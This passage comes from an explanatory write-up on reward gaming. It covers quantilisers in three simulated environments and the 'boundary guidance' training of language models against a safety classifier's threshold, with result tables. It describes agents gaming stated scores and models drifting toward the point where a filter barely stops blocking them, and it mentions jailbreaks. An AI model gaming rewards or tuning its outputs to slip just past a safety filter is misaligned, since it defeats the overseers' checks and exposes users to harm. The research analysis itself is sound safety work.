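In the example k is 0 and c is 1, so the formula gives the full loss of 9. If hidden benefits have no upper bound, the guarantee disappears. If hidden harm has a known maximum but hidden benefits do not, either pure imitation or pure optimisation offers a better guarantee than anything in between. Carey also shows that a strategy has no guarantee if it can choose actions that never appear in the demonstrations. Methods that maximise a weighted sum of imitation and reward therefore have no guarantee, because they may choose one of these actions.

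Carey tested the idea in three simulated environments where the stated score differed from what the designer wanted. In Mountain Car, the stated score rewarded being far to the right, although the goal was to reach the finish quickly. In Hopper, a one-legged robot earned points for leaning forward, but the designer wanted it to stay up and move ahead. In Video Pinball, the designer wanted a high game score without trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilisers learned to imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations from each task's set, which contained between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations.

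In all three environments, agents trained to maximise the stated score did well on it but badly on the true goal, where the quantilisers beat them. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 did substantially better in Hopper than plain imitation of all the demonstrations, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two environments. Video Pinball was the only environment where the theory gave a guarantee. The experiments are good evidence that staying close to demonstrations prevents gaming, but weaker evidence that selecting the best demonstrations adds much.

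### Rewarding distance from a filter's threshold

The designer can also pay the optimiser to stay away from the threshold. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, try this with language models whose answers pass through a safety classifier. The classifier gives each answer a score t between 0 and 1, where higher means more likely to be unsafe, and the system blocks answers that score 0.5 or more. Their training method, boundary guidance, uses the reward

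u + |t − 0.5|,

where u is a rating of the answer's quality from a separate reward model.

Ball and Haupt reason that showing an answer becomes less valuable as t rises, while blocking it becomes more valuable. If the threshold sits where the two values are equal, the system's overall reward is lowest there and rises on both sides, because clearly safe answers get through and clearly unsafe ones are easy to block.

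They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion. The 7,880 training prompts included ordinary requests, harmful questions and jailbreaks, which are written to bypass a model's safety training. GPT-4.1 scored the results after filtering from 0 to 3 for harmfulness and from 1 to 4 for helpfulness. The last column gives the share of answers to jailbreaks with t below 0.1 or above 0.9, before and after training.

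| Model | Harmfulness before | Change in harmfulness | Change in helpfulness | Clear of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.27 | −0.09 | +0.13 | 80% → 97% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.19 | −0.15 | +0.03 | 87% → 97% |
| Gemma 9B | 0.07 | −0.03 | +0.03 | 93% → 97% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.14 | −0.11 | −0.05 | 92% → 100% |

Harmfulness fell in every model. The gains in helpfulness were statistically significant for Qwen 0.5B and Gemma, but the helpfulness changes in the other two models were not. Each figure comes from a single training run.

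The scores moved away from the threshold, but Ball and Haupt do not measure whether ordinary fine-tuning moves them towards it. They argue that a model trained only to avoid being blocked will often end up near the threshold. This is plausible if safer answers are less useful, since the model then gains nothing by making its answers safer than the filter requires. To test this, they would have to train a model that way and plot its scores. Their figures cover only the models before training and after boundary guidance, and at least 80 per cent of the jailbreak answers were already clear of the threshold before training.

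They do compare boundary guidance with training on the quality rating u alone.

| Model | Harmfulness, u alone | Harmfulness, boundary guidance | Helpfulness, u alone | Helpfulness, boundary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.17 | 2.38 | 2.26 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.03 | 0.04 | 2.76 | 2.75 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.11 | 0.04 | 2.65 | 2.66 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 2.79 | 2.71 |

Adding the distance term clearly helped only Gemma. The smallest model did better on both measures without the term. Most of the improvement in the Qwen models could therefore come from training on the quality rating alone.

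When trained on the distance term alone, the three larger models kept their helpfulness and still became less harmful, so the classifier's signal was enough for them. But Qwen 0.5B's helpfulness fell from 2.13 to 1.40, close to the score of 1 for an outright refusal. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same models, harmfulness again fell in all four, but helpfulness rose only for Qwen 14B.

As long as something enforces the limit of 10, a bonus of 12 per unit of distance from it leads the firm to settle at a load of 8, just as a price of 12 would. But because the designer measures distance from the official limit, the firm gains 12 for each unit by which that limit rises, whereas under the price it gains nothing from a higher limit. Without enforcement, the firm does far better above the limit, scoring 392 at a load of 32 compared with 152 at a load of 8.

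A language model can move in the same two directions, and only the filter makes the unsafe one acceptable. Ball and Haupt tested a version that relied more heavily on the filter. When the classifier rated a prompt as unsafe, the reward was higher for more clearly unsafe answers, which should have been easier to block. The system blocked 305 answers from Qwen 14B instead of 33. Harmfulness still rose by 0.09 to 0.13 in three of the four models, because the filter missed some of the answers that training had made worse. Helpfulness fell by 0.22 to 0.25 in all four.
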